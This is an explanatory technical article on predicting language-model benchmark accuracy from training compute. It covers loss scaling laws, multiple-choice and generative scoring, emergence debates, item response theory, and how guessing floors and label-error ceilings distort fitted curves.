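# Predicting benchmark accuracy from training compute, and why aggregate benchmark curves are hard to fit

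## What is being predicted, and from what?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. Developers train the model on a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. They then test it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Benchmark accuracy is the share of those questions that the model gets right. The forecasting problem is to predict that share before anyone trains the model, from the amount of computation planned for it and the scores of smaller models.

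Developers want such forecasts because they choose between training datasets and recipes by trying them on small models first. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out that benchmark scores guide much of this work. A forecast also helps to justify a training run that is too expensive to repeat. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) add that governments and economists are interested too, and cite OpenAI's view that knowing a model's capabilities before training would improve decisions about safety and deployment.

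### Training compute

Training compute, written C, is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Nearly everyone in the field uses an estimate from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*:

C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, another 4N. A model with 7 billion parameters and 140 billion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (140 × 10⁹), or about 5.9 × 10²¹ FLOPs. The estimate leaves out some work that grows with the length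 of the text the model reads at once, but for large models this work is a small part of the total.

The same compute can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. The tokens-per-parameter ratio, D/N, describes the split; in the example it is 20. Kaplan and colleagues thought most of any extra compute should go into model size. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and concluded instead that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this by training Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens). On MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

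Twenty tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for a fixed training budget. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so many developers deliberately train far past that ratio, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes. One of the models whose scores Bhagia and colleagues set out to predict has 7 billion parameters and was trained on almost 4 trillion tokens, well over 500 per parameter. Compute alone therefore doesn't fully describe a model, and a forecast based only on compute has to assume a ratio of tokens to parameters.

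### The loss scaling law

The quantity that training pushes down is the loss: the average, over all tokens in a text, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect one would have a loss of 0. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls as a power law in parameters, data and compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Doubling the parameters, for instance, multiplied the loss by about 0.95 when nothing else was holding the model back. Hoffmann and colleagues then put size and data into one formula:

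L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, N, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text, D. Researchers estimate the five constants (E, A, B, α and β) from models they have already trained, mostly small ones, and then insert the N and D of a larger model to predict its loss.

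The constants are hard to estimate correctly. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published chart and found that Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting procedure had stopped too early. The faulty constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones (E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.35, B = 2085, β = 0.37) imply about 20, in line with Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, also found a ratio of about 20 using three parameter counts that differed by up to 15%.

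With the corrected constants, before rounding, the formula gives these losses for three imaginary models:

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOPs) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 2.17 |
| 1 billion | 980 billion | 980 | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 2.26 |
| 22 billion | 443 billion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²² | 2.05 |

The first two models used the same training compute but ended up at different losses. The third used ten times as much compute as the first and has about a third less avoidable loss, the part above E. The typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct token rises from 11% for the first model to 13% for the third. Neither figure alone is enough to predict the share of exam questions a model will answer correctly.

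### How a benchmark becomes a score

Many benchmarks are multiple choice, and they are usually scored from the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers, without the model writing anything. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a school science question about whether the Earth's core is mainly basalt, iron, magma or quartz. In the cloze format, the evaluator gives the model the question without the options, then computes the log-probability of each option as the continuation by summing the log-probabilities of its tokens. The option with the highest total counts as the model's answer.

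This rule favours short answers, since each further token adds a negative number to the sum. Suppose one option has two tokens with probability 0.3 each and another has five tokens with probability 0.5 each. The totals are −2.4 and −3.5, so the rule selects the short option, but the averages per token are −1.2 and −0.7, which would favour the long one. Evaluators therefore often divide the total by the answer's length in tokens, characters or bytes. The Language Model Evaluation Harness, a widely used open-source program, reports accuracy without this correction as "acc" and accuracy after dividing by bytes as "acc_norm", as its developers explain in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). Another correction divides the probability of an answer by its probability without the question, which helps when the right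 option contains rare words.

In the lettered format, which is closer to a human exam, the prompt lists the options as A, B, C and D, and the evaluator compares the probabilities the model assigns to the four letters. Weak models often cannot handle this format, whatever they know about the subject. On ARC-Challenge, a set of harder science questions, Biderman and colleagues measured 40.2% for Falcon-7B in the cloze format and 25.9% in the lettered one, which is about what guessing would give. The stronger Mistral-7B did better with letters, scoring 72.4% against 50.1% in the cloze format. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without its scoring rule, and extrapolating from small models to large ones requires keeping that rule fixed.

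For questions with open answers, such as trivia or school mathematics, the model generates text, and the evaluator extracts the final answer with a pattern-matching rule and marks it correct if it matches the reference exactly. A correct answer can be marked wrong if the extraction rule doesn't handle its layout.

Code allows a more direct check, which is to run it. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each; a program counts as correct only if it passes all the tests for its problem. Models usually generate text with some randomness, so a second attempt may succeed where the first failed. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. Chen and colleagues estimate it by drawing n attempts, counting the c correct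 ones, and computing

pass@k = 1 − (n−c choose k) / (n choose k)

for each problem, then averaging over problems. With ten attempts of which three are correct, pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 0.53. The choice of k matters a great deal. Codex, the model in that study, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each, and a version with further training solved 37.7% with one attempt and 77.5% within a hundred.

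### Chance level

A model that guesses at random on multiple-choice questions with q options has an expected accuracy of 1/q. This chance level is 25% on MMLU, 50% on the two-option physical-reasoning benchmark PIQA, and 20% on CommonsenseQA, which has five options. If the number of options varies between questions, the chance level is the average of 1/q over all questions. *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* (2026) notes that this is not the same as the score from always choosing the most frequent correct letter, which depends on how the correct answers are distributed among the letters. On open questions and code, the chance level is practically zero.

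To put benchmarks on a common scale, researchers often use normalised accuracy:

Q′ = (Q − Q_random) / (1 − Q_random)

where Q is the measured accuracy and Q_random the chance level. Guessing then gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1. Chinchilla's 67.6% on MMLU becomes (0.676 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.57. Its 81.8% on PIQA becomes 0.64, so a gap of 14 points between the two benchmarks shrinks to about 7. An unlucky small model can come out below zero.

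The chance level can itself be measured. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained ten tiny models, each with less than 10¹⁷ FLOPs, and used their average score as Q_random. Presumably this accounts for cases where the scoring rule shifts the score of a model with no skill at the task slightly away from 1/q, for example by favoring short answers.

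### Model ladders, fits and predictions

The small models behind a forecast usually form a model ladder, a series trained with one recipe at increasing compute. Bhagia and colleagues, who named the method, trained sixteen models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They trained each size at four lengths, from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. Their targets were two models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The ladder and target models shared essentially the same architecture and the same mixture of training data, so they differed mainly in scale. Training the whole ladder took less than 1% of the compute used for the two targets together.

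Two measures of error are common in this literature. Mean absolute error is the average of |predicted − actual| over a set of models or benchmarks, here in percentage points of accuracy. Mean relative error is the average of |predicted − actual| / actual. Two benchmarks can have similar absolute errors but very different relative errors. In one test by Krajewski and colleagues, the mean absolute error was 1.9 points on ARC-Easy, a set of easier science questions, and 1.5 points on LBPP, a set of programming problems. The relative errors were 2.4% and 13.4%, respectively. The relative error was higher on LBPP because the models solved few of its problems, so a small miss was a large fraction of the score.

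It matters even more which models the error is measured on. A formula with several adjustable constants can fit the ladder closely, and curves that nearly agree on those points can diverge beyond them. A small error on the ladder therefore shows a good fit, but a good prediction requires a small error on a model left out of the fitting, which is harder to achieve. Bhagia and colleagues report both errors. They applied the loss formula above to the loss on the correct answers of eight benchmarks, and its error on the ladder was between 0.2% and 1.2%, depending on the benchmark. For the larger models, the average error was 5.2% at 7 billion parameters and 6.6% at 13 billion.

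Even ordinary training loss, the most predictable quantity in the field, is harder to predict at compute levels far above those used for fitting. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, fitted the formula to all the Chinchilla data and got good results up to the largest runs. When they fitted only the low-compute runs and left a fiftyfold gap in compute before the test runs, the predictions were noticeably worse, and widening the gap made them worse still.

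Krajewski and colleagues compared two formulas that predict accuracy directly from training compute. The more flexible formula fit the small models more closely but had a larger average error on the larger models, 2.0 points against 1.5 for the simpler formula. That difference is small compared with the variation between benchmarks, so it is weak evidence for the simpler formula, but it does show that closeness of fit is a poor way to choose between them.

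Studies also vary a lot in how far they extrapolate. Krajewski and colleagues tested their predictions on larger models that used at most 6.7 times the highest compute in the fitting data. Bhagia and colleagues predicted the accuracy of two models that used roughly 80 and 200 times the compute of their largest ladder model. An error of two points is a much stronger result at 80 or 200 times the compute than at 6.7 times.

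## Why is the score on one question harder to predict than the loss?

Training loss is an average over billions of tokens, so no single token has much effect on it. The answer to a benchmark question may be only a few tokens long, and the loss on those tokens may not follow the training loss closely. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out that loss varies from document to document, and that a question unlike anything in the training data also tests how well the model generalises.

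The score is even harder to predict because an evaluator takes several steps to turn the model's probabilities into right or wrong. In their 2024 paper on why benchmark scores are hard to predict, Schaeffer and colleagues described these steps for multiple-choice questions and measured how much of the relationship with training compute remained after each one.

### From log-probability to right or wrong

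Take a question with four options in the cloze format. The starting point is the loss on the correct answer, given the question:

ℓ = −log p_vocab(correct)

The subscript is there because the model spreads its probability over its whole vocabulary at every token. The correct answer competes with every possible continuation, including many that are not among the four options. Undoing the logarithm gives the vocabulary probability:

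p_vocab(correct) = exp(−ℓ)

The evaluator then ignores everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. The result is the choice probability:

p_choices(correct) = p_vocab(correct) / Σᵢ p_vocab(option i)

Accuracy on the question is 1 if the correct answer has the highest choice probability of the four, and 0 otherwise.

Here is how three imaginary models of increasing size might do on one question:

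| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the correct answer | 4.61 | 3.91 | 3.22 |
| Vocabulary probability, correct answer | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| Vocabulary probability, wrong answers | 0.008, 0.004, 0.003 | 0.030, 0.006, 0.004 | 0.025, 0.010, 0.005 |
| Choice probability, correct answer | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The probability of the correct answer doubles each time and the loss falls by 0.69, so the trend is easy to extend to a fourth model. But the accuracy goes from 1 to 0 and back to 1, because the medium model gives one of the wrong answers a higher probability than the correct one.

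### How much of the trend survives

Schaeffer and colleagues looked for this effect in five families of openly available models, including Pythia, whose models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. For most families, they also used checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. They ran the models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question and each kind of score, they calculated the correlation between training compute and the score across the models in a family. They mainly used rank correlation, which is 1 if the scores rise in exactly the same order as compute and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

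On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. Converting the log-probability to a probability doesn't change a rank correlation, because the scores stay in the same order. Rescaling the probabilities so that those of the listed options sum to one cut the share of questions above 0.75 to about 40%, and scoring each answer as right or wrong lowered it further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern. For each of three correlation measures, the scores ranked in the same order in at least 82% of the combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic.

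Part of the drop at the right-or-wrong step occurs because a score with only two values cannot match a full ranking of models by compute. Even if every model below some level of compute gets a question wrong and every model above it gets it right, the correlation is at most about 0.87. It exceeds 0.75 only if between a quarter and three quarters of the models answer correctly. This doesn't affect the earlier fall from 90% to 40%, where the scores are still continuous. The study measured correlations among existing models and did not test forecasts of new ones.

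A natural remedy is a soft metric, a continuous score that replaces right or wrong. The Brier score is a common choice:

Brier = Σᵢ (yᵢ − p_choices(option i))²

Here yᵢ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. A perfect answer scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. The Brier score does not jump when one option narrowly overtakes another. But it is calculated from the choice probabilities, so it still depends on how much probability the model gives the wrong answers. The three imaginary models score 0.50, 0.71 and 0.37, so the medium model still does worse than the small one. On ARC-Challenge, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the Brier score correlated with compute about as well as the choice probability did.

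### Probability on the wrong answers

Suppose the correct answer to a four-choice question has a probability of 0.4 and the three wrong answers share the other 0.6. The model is right if each wrong answer has 0.2, but wrong if one of them has all 0.6. Schaeffer and colleagues give this example, in which the Brier score also differs, at 0.48 in the first case and 0.72 in the second. With four options, the model is always right when the correct answer's probability is above 0.5 and always wrong when it is below 0.25. Between those values, the result depends on whether the most probable wrong answer has a higher probability than the correct one.

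A model may prefer a wrong answer because it misreads the question. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, give an MMLU question about where, according to the second law of thermodynamics, heat "doesn't flow from". The correct option is "cold to hot without external energy". Models trained with less than about 3 × 10²² FLOPs gave it an average probability of 0.18, the lowest of the four options. They gave 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be correct if the question asked where heat does flow from. Wu and Lo think that small models overlook the negation. If so, a model that improves at physics before it improves at negation will get worse at this question as it grows.

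More often, wrong answers gain probability because they are plausible text on the right subject. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) reports results on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. Larger models had lower perplexity, the exponential of the loss, on both correct and incorrect options. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the probabilities of correct and wrong answers tend to rise together, but only loosely. For a given probability on the correct answer, the probability on the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude. They suggest fitting a separate trend to every wrong answer of every question, but leave open whether such trends would extrapolate.

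Taking the wrong answers into account can even reverse a trend. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) measured how much models gain from retrieved documents. Retrieval raised the probability of the correct answer most for smaller models with less training. But when that probability was measured relative to those of the wrong answers, the gain was greatest for larger models with more training. This reversal appeared before answers were scored as right or wrong.

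Another option is to ignore the wrong answers and track only the probability of the correct one. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *DataDecide*. They trained models of 14 sizes on 25 datasets and checked whether they could use the small models to predict which datasets would give the highest accuracy at 1 billion parameters. On five of ten benchmarks, the raw probability of the correct answer was a better guide at small scale than either accuracy or soft metrics that also count the wrong answers.

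The total probability of all the options worked about as well as the raw probability of the correct one. This suggests that the signal comes largely from familiarity with the kind of text in the benchmark, and less from knowing the answers. Once the smaller models used more than a tenth of the target model's compute, accuracy and the metrics that include wrong answers tended to predict better than the raw probability. The raw probability is easier to measure in a weak model, but it leaves out information about the wrong answers, which matters more as models improve.

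### Answers that the model writes itself

When a model writes its own answer, there is no list of wrong options to beat. The difficulty is that many tokens may all have to be right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, then for an answer of L tokens

accuracy ≈ p^L

For an answer of 50 tokens this gives:

| Probability per token, p | Loss per token | Expected wrong tokens | All 50 right |
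|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 95% |

From the second row to the third, the model goes from 95% to 99% reliable on each token, and its score rises from 8% to 61%. This rise is predictable in principle, since p^L is the same as exp(−L × loss per token), but low scores are hard to measure. With p = 0.90, about one attempt in 190 succeeds, so a test of a hundred questions will more often than not record no successes, and the model will look the same as one with no ability.

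The formula comes from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They acknowledge that the independence assumption is false, as is the assumption that p is the same for every token, and offer the result as an approximation. It can fail in either direction:

- **Uneven difficulty.** Suppose a model always gets 49 of the 50 tokens right but gets the remaining one right only 5% of the time. The average p is 0.981, for which the formula predicts 38%. The true score is 5%.
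- **Clustered errors.** Suppose a model writes 95% of its answers perfectly and gets every token wrong in the rest. Here p is 0.95 and the formula predicts 8%, but the true score is 95%.

Longer solutions also depart from the formula p^L because graders of mathematics problems usually check only the final answer, which a model can reach by many routes, sometimes after correcting a slip. L is then much smaller than the length of the text, and hard to determine. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) proposes a different formula, in which a model corrects its errors successfully until the task passes a threshold of complexity, after which accuracy drops fast. Under p^L, accuracy declines from the first token. The threshold follows from a simplifying assumption about the form of the errors, and the paper does not test its core assumption.

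Sampling many answers to the same question avoids some of these problems, because the success rate is then continuous. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) stress this difference between pass@k and multiple-choice accuracy in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*. They tested Pythia checkpoints on 128 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The pass rate closely tracked the average probability that a model assigned to written-out reference solutions. The fitted constants stayed about the same even when the fit used only models with up to 100,000 times less compute than the largest one. However, predictions for the largest model from this relationship were only about as accurate as those based on compute.

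### Does the metric create the jumps?

Emergence is when accuracy stays near chance over a range of scale and then rises quickly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many reported cases come from the choice of metric. Even if the loss per token falls smoothly, a metric that requires every token to be right will produce a steep curve, as in the table above. A metric that counts only the top-ranked option can do the same.

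"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the choice of metric, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact matching, the ability seemed to appear suddenly when the answer had four or five digits. Improvement was smooth when the same outputs were scored by token edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to correct the answer. With more test questions, even the smallest models had exact-match accuracy above chance, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as p^L, where p is the probability of getting each token right and L is the number of tokens.

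They also reviewed claims of emergence on BIG-Bench and found that more than 92% involved either exact matching or right-or-wrong multiple choice. Many benchmarks are scored in these ways, so the figure alone is weak evidence that the scoring causes the jumps. Two experiments are more persuasive. In the first, jumps in the multiple-choice accuracy of LaMDA, a family of Google models, disappeared under the Brier score. In the second, image classifiers that improved steadily with size appeared to improve abruptly when the researchers counted a success only if a model classified every image in a set correctly. They concluded that some reported jumps are artefacts, but did not rule out real ones.

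Other jumps remain when the metric changes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) describes three BIG-Bench tasks with written answers where scores jump under every available metric, including BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which give partial credit for resembling a reference answer. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo showed in simulations that BLEU and a version of ROUGE are very sensitive to small changes in the error rate. This weakens the evidence, but it doesn't explain the jumps under BLEURT, which works differently.

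Du and colleagues give a stronger reply. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them throughout training. Performance improved steadily from the start on eight of twelve benchmarks. On the other four, which were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, it stayed at the level of guessing until the training loss fell to about 2.2. That number depends on their data and tokenizer, so it doesn't apply to other models. For MMLU and C-Eval, they repeated the analysis with two soft metrics, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score, and the turning point remained.

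Du and colleagues explain why the Brier score improved before the turning point without any progress on the task. Suppose the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters A to D. A model that always puts all its probability on A has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives each letter 0.25 has a score of 0.75. Neither has learned anything about the questions, so an improvement from 1.5 to 0.75 can come from less confident guessing alone. Du and colleagues suspect that this also explains the smooth LaMDA curves. They infer that those scores were divided by the number of options, in which case only the largest model did better than guessing.

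Wu and Lo removed part of this problem with a variant of the Brier score, −(1 − p_choices(correct))², which ignores how probability is divided among the wrong answers. Across 56 models, accuracy on a Persian question-answering test had jumped, but scores under the new metric rose smoothly. Scores on MMLU and a set of arithmetic questions still rose sharply under the new metric.

Partial credit can also rate a badly wrong answer as nearly correct. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724, where the answer 2724 is only one edit away from the correct one but is off by 7,000. Edit distance may well give a smoother curve for forecasting, but someone who needs correct sums still has to convert the predicted edit distance into accuracy.

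These results suggest that only some jumps come from the metric. The 2023 argument depends on the loss on the correct answer falling smoothly, which seems not to happen on some questions. In the lettered format, a model that has learned to reply with one of four letters but cannot tell the options apart will give the correct letter a probability of about 0.25. Until it can tell them apart, its loss on that letter stays near 1.39 even as its loss on ordinary text improves, so no soft metric will show a trend.

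## What shape does the curve take when many questions are averaged?

Benchmark accuracy averages hundreds or thousands of questions, so it is steadier than the score on any one of them. But averaging doesn't produce a curve as simple as the one training loss follows. The shape depends on the mix of questions, and small models' results provide little information about the questions they cannot yet answer.

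### From single questions to the benchmark

Item response theory, a branch of psychometrics, describes how the chance of a correct answer depends on the person and the question. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, apply it to language models. The probability that a model trained with compute C answers question j correctly is

P_j(C) = σ(d_j(a log C + b − z_j))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape. The model's ability is a log C + b, which in their data grows roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. Question j has difficulty z_j and steepness d_j, which is how quickly the probability rises as ability passes the difficulty. If a model always gives the same answer, the probability can stand for the share of training runs, differing only in random seed, that would produce a model with the right answer.

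The scale of ability is arbitrary, so we can set a = 1 and b = 0 and use logarithms to base ten. A question with z = 20 then has a threshold of 10²⁰ FLOPs, the compute at which the probability is 50%. With d = 2, the probability rises from 10% to 90% as compute increases about 160-fold, or 2.2 orders of magnitude.

Benchmark accuracy is the mean over all J questions:

Q(C) = (1/J) Σⱼ P_j(C)

In general this sum has no simpler formula. According to the textbook *The Basics of Item Response Theory*, its curve is sometimes a smooth S, sometimes nearly straight over much of its range, and sometimes interrupted by a small plateau.

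As d_j grows, each question's curve turns into a step, where every model below the threshold gets the question wrong and every model above it gets it right. Psychometricians call this the Guttman case, which the Council of Europe's *Item Response Theory* contrasts with the continuous curves of ordinary item response models. Accuracy at compute C is then the share of questions with thresholds at or below C. This is the cumulative distribution of the thresholds, so the shape of the average curve can vary as much as that distribution does.

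Any non-decreasing curve from 0 to 100% is therefore possible. A benchmark of 1,000 questions stays within 0.1 percentage points of a given curve if the first question's threshold is where the curve reaches 0.1%, the second's is where it reaches 0.2%, and so on.

Gradual curves for individual questions somewhat restrict the shape of the average. If every question has d = 2, the average cannot rise by more than 50 points per tenfold increase in compute, and sharp corners become rounded. Bends that extend over several factors of ten of compute remain.

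A bell-shaped spread of difficulties gives a much simpler result. Suppose the thresholds follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of s factors of ten, and all questions have the same steepness d. The average is then close to another logistic curve, with its midpoint at the mean threshold and a lower steepness:

d_benchmark ≈ d / √(1 + πd²s²/8)

With d = 2 and s = 1.5, the steepness falls to about 0.94. Accuracy on the benchmark rises from 10% to 90% over about 4.5 factors of ten in compute, twice as many as for a single question. A well-chosen logistic curve stays within about one percentage point of the true average, so a logistic is the right formula to fit to this benchmark.

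*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of curve to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale. It gives each benchmark one logistic curve and interprets the slope as a measure of how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. That interpretation is reasonable if the difficulties form a single cluster.

### Two groups of questions

Now suppose that half of a benchmark's questions have a threshold of 10²⁰ FLOPs and the other half 10²⁴, all with d = 2. A forecaster has models trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ FLOPs and fits a logistic curve to their accuracy. All scores in the table are percentages:

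| Training compute (FLOPs) | Easy group | Hard group | Benchmark | Fitted logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 10¹⁹ | 11.9 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 10²⁰ | 50.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 | 19.1 |
| 10²¹ | 88.1 | 0.2 | 44.2 | 51.5 |
| 10²² | 98.2 | 1.8 | 50.0 | 82.7 |
| 10²³ | 99.8 | 11.9 | 55.8 | 95.6 |
| 10²⁴ | 100.0 | 50.0 | 75.0 | 99.0 |

The fit uses the log-odds, log(Q/(1 − Q)), which turn a logistic curve into a straight line. For the first four models, the log-odds are −4.70, −2.76, −1.10 and −0.23. The least-squares line through these points rises by 1.51 per factor of ten in compute and reaches 3.07 at 10²³ FLOPs, or 95.6% accuracy. This is 40 percentage points above the true accuracy of 55.8%. The forecast is too high because the early rise came entirely from the easy questions, and extending the line assumes that the rest of the benchmark will follow at the same pace.

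The four points do suggest that a standard logistic curve is the wrong shape. Its log-odds would rise by equal steps, but here the steps shrink from 1.94 to 1.66 to 0.86. A careful forecaster might therefore let the curve level off below 100%. A logistic with a ceiling of 50% fits all four points to within 0.13 percentage points and predicts 49.9% at 10²³ FLOPs, only six points too low. But it also predicts 50.0% at 10²⁴, where the true figure is 75%.

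No other formula can solve this problem from the same four scores. If the hard group's threshold were 10³⁰ FLOPs instead of 10²⁴, accuracy at 10²¹ would change by only 0.12 points, or about one question in 800, so the small models' scores contain almost no information about when the second rise will begin. Looking at individual questions would at least show that there is one half that the models almost always get wrong, but not how much compute they would need to start getting them right.

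The questions in real benchmarks also differ a lot, though they rarely divide this neatly. In *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had each model in a series of small models answer every question 100 times, then grouped questions with similar pass rates. On BBH, a collection of hard tasks from BIG-Bench, the groups' accuracy started to rise at different levels of compute, rose at different speeds and levelled off at different values.

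Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 questions from five benchmarks. All 31 models were right on the same 17.3% of the questions and wrong on another 9.8%. If later models began to answer that 9.8% correctly, a trend fitted to these 31 would not show the resulting rise in accuracy.

Krajewski and colleagues acknowledge that the trend depends heavily on a benchmark's composition. They treat it as an empirical question whether one formula can still describe many benchmarks.

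The mix of questions also weakens the link between average loss and average accuracy. Suppose the chance of answering an open question correctly is exp(−ℓ), where ℓ is the loss on the correct answer. If the losses on two questions are both 2, average accuracy is 13.5%. If they are 0.1 and 3.9, the average loss is still 2 but average accuracy is 46%. This happens because average loss is the mean of the probabilities' negative logarithms rather than of the probabilities themselves.

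When the losses differ little, the gain in average accuracy is about e^(−μ)σ²/2, where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the losses. Xu and colleagues give the correction as σ²/(2μ), which isn't the standard expansion. The error doesn't affect the formula they fit, because they drop the term after grouping questions of similar difficulty.

### Guessing, wrong labels and questions that get worse

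So far every question has risen from 0 to 100%. The next table starts with a benchmark that follows a single broad S-curve, with its midpoint at 10²² FLOPs and a steepness of 1, and then adds three complications. The scores are again percentages:

| Training compute (FLOPs) | S-curve alone | With guessing among four options | Guessing, 10% of labels wrong | Guessing, 30% of questions get worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
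| 10¹⁶ | 0.2 | 25.2 | 25.2 | 25.1 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.8 | 26.3 | 26.2 | 25.1 |
| 10²⁰ | 11.9 | 33.9 | 32.7 | 24.7 |
| 10²² | 50.0 | 62.5 | 57.5 | 43.8 |
| 10²⁴ | 88.1 | 91.1 | 82.3 | 63.7 |
| 10²⁶ | 98.2 | 98.7 | 88.8 | 69.1 |

Guessing puts a floor under accuracy. If a model solves a question with probability S and otherwise guesses correctly with probability g, its accuracy is g + (1 − g)S. This compresses the curve into the range between g and 1 and makes its early rise hard to see. Between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ FLOPs, the share of questions the model solves without guessing increases about sevenfold, but accuracy rises by only 1.1 points.

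Wrong labels add a ceiling. Suppose the answer key marks a wrong option as correct on a share m of the questions. On those questions a model that guesses still matches the key with probability g, but a model that knows the true answer never does. The average is then

Q = g + (1 − g − m)S

which approaches 1 − m as the model improves. Each mislabelled question therefore gets worse with scale, falling from the chance level to zero. A forecaster who assumes a ceiling of 100% will misread the slowdown near 90% as a sign that the remaining questions are very hard.

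Label errors are common enough to matter. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the answers of 114 models to look for suspicious questions in seven benchmarks. Of the flagged questions, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. Some errors were in labels that benchmark makers had copied from older datasets.

A model can also score above the ceiling if it has learned the answer key's errors. Land found that one reward model (a model that scores other models' answers) agreed with the detected wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Prior exposure to the benchmark or excessive tuning towards it would explain this. Label errors could also lead practitioners to choose the weaker model, according to earlier research cited in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025).

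Leaving out the floor or the ceiling can make a forecast much less accurate. Xu and colleagues fit this formula to each of their groups of questions:

Q = g + (1 − g) exp(−aC^(−b) − c)

The floor is g, and c keeps the curve below 100% however large C becomes. The full method predicted the BBH score of a model with 70 billion parameters to within 0.5 points. Without c the error was 4.1 points, and without g it was 11.7. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, removing either one raised the error from 1.4 points to about 4. These figures come from a single large model, so the exact sizes of the errors mean little.

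In the last column of the table, 30% of the questions have a tempting wrong answer. The smallest models guess on these and score 25%, while larger models choose the tempting answer and score zero, with the change centred on 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Accuracy on the other 70% is the same as in the guessing column. Average accuracy stays near 25% up to 10²⁰ FLOPs because the losses on the tempting questions offset steady gains on the rest. It then climbs quickly, which looks like emergence even though accuracy on the ordinary questions was improving all along.

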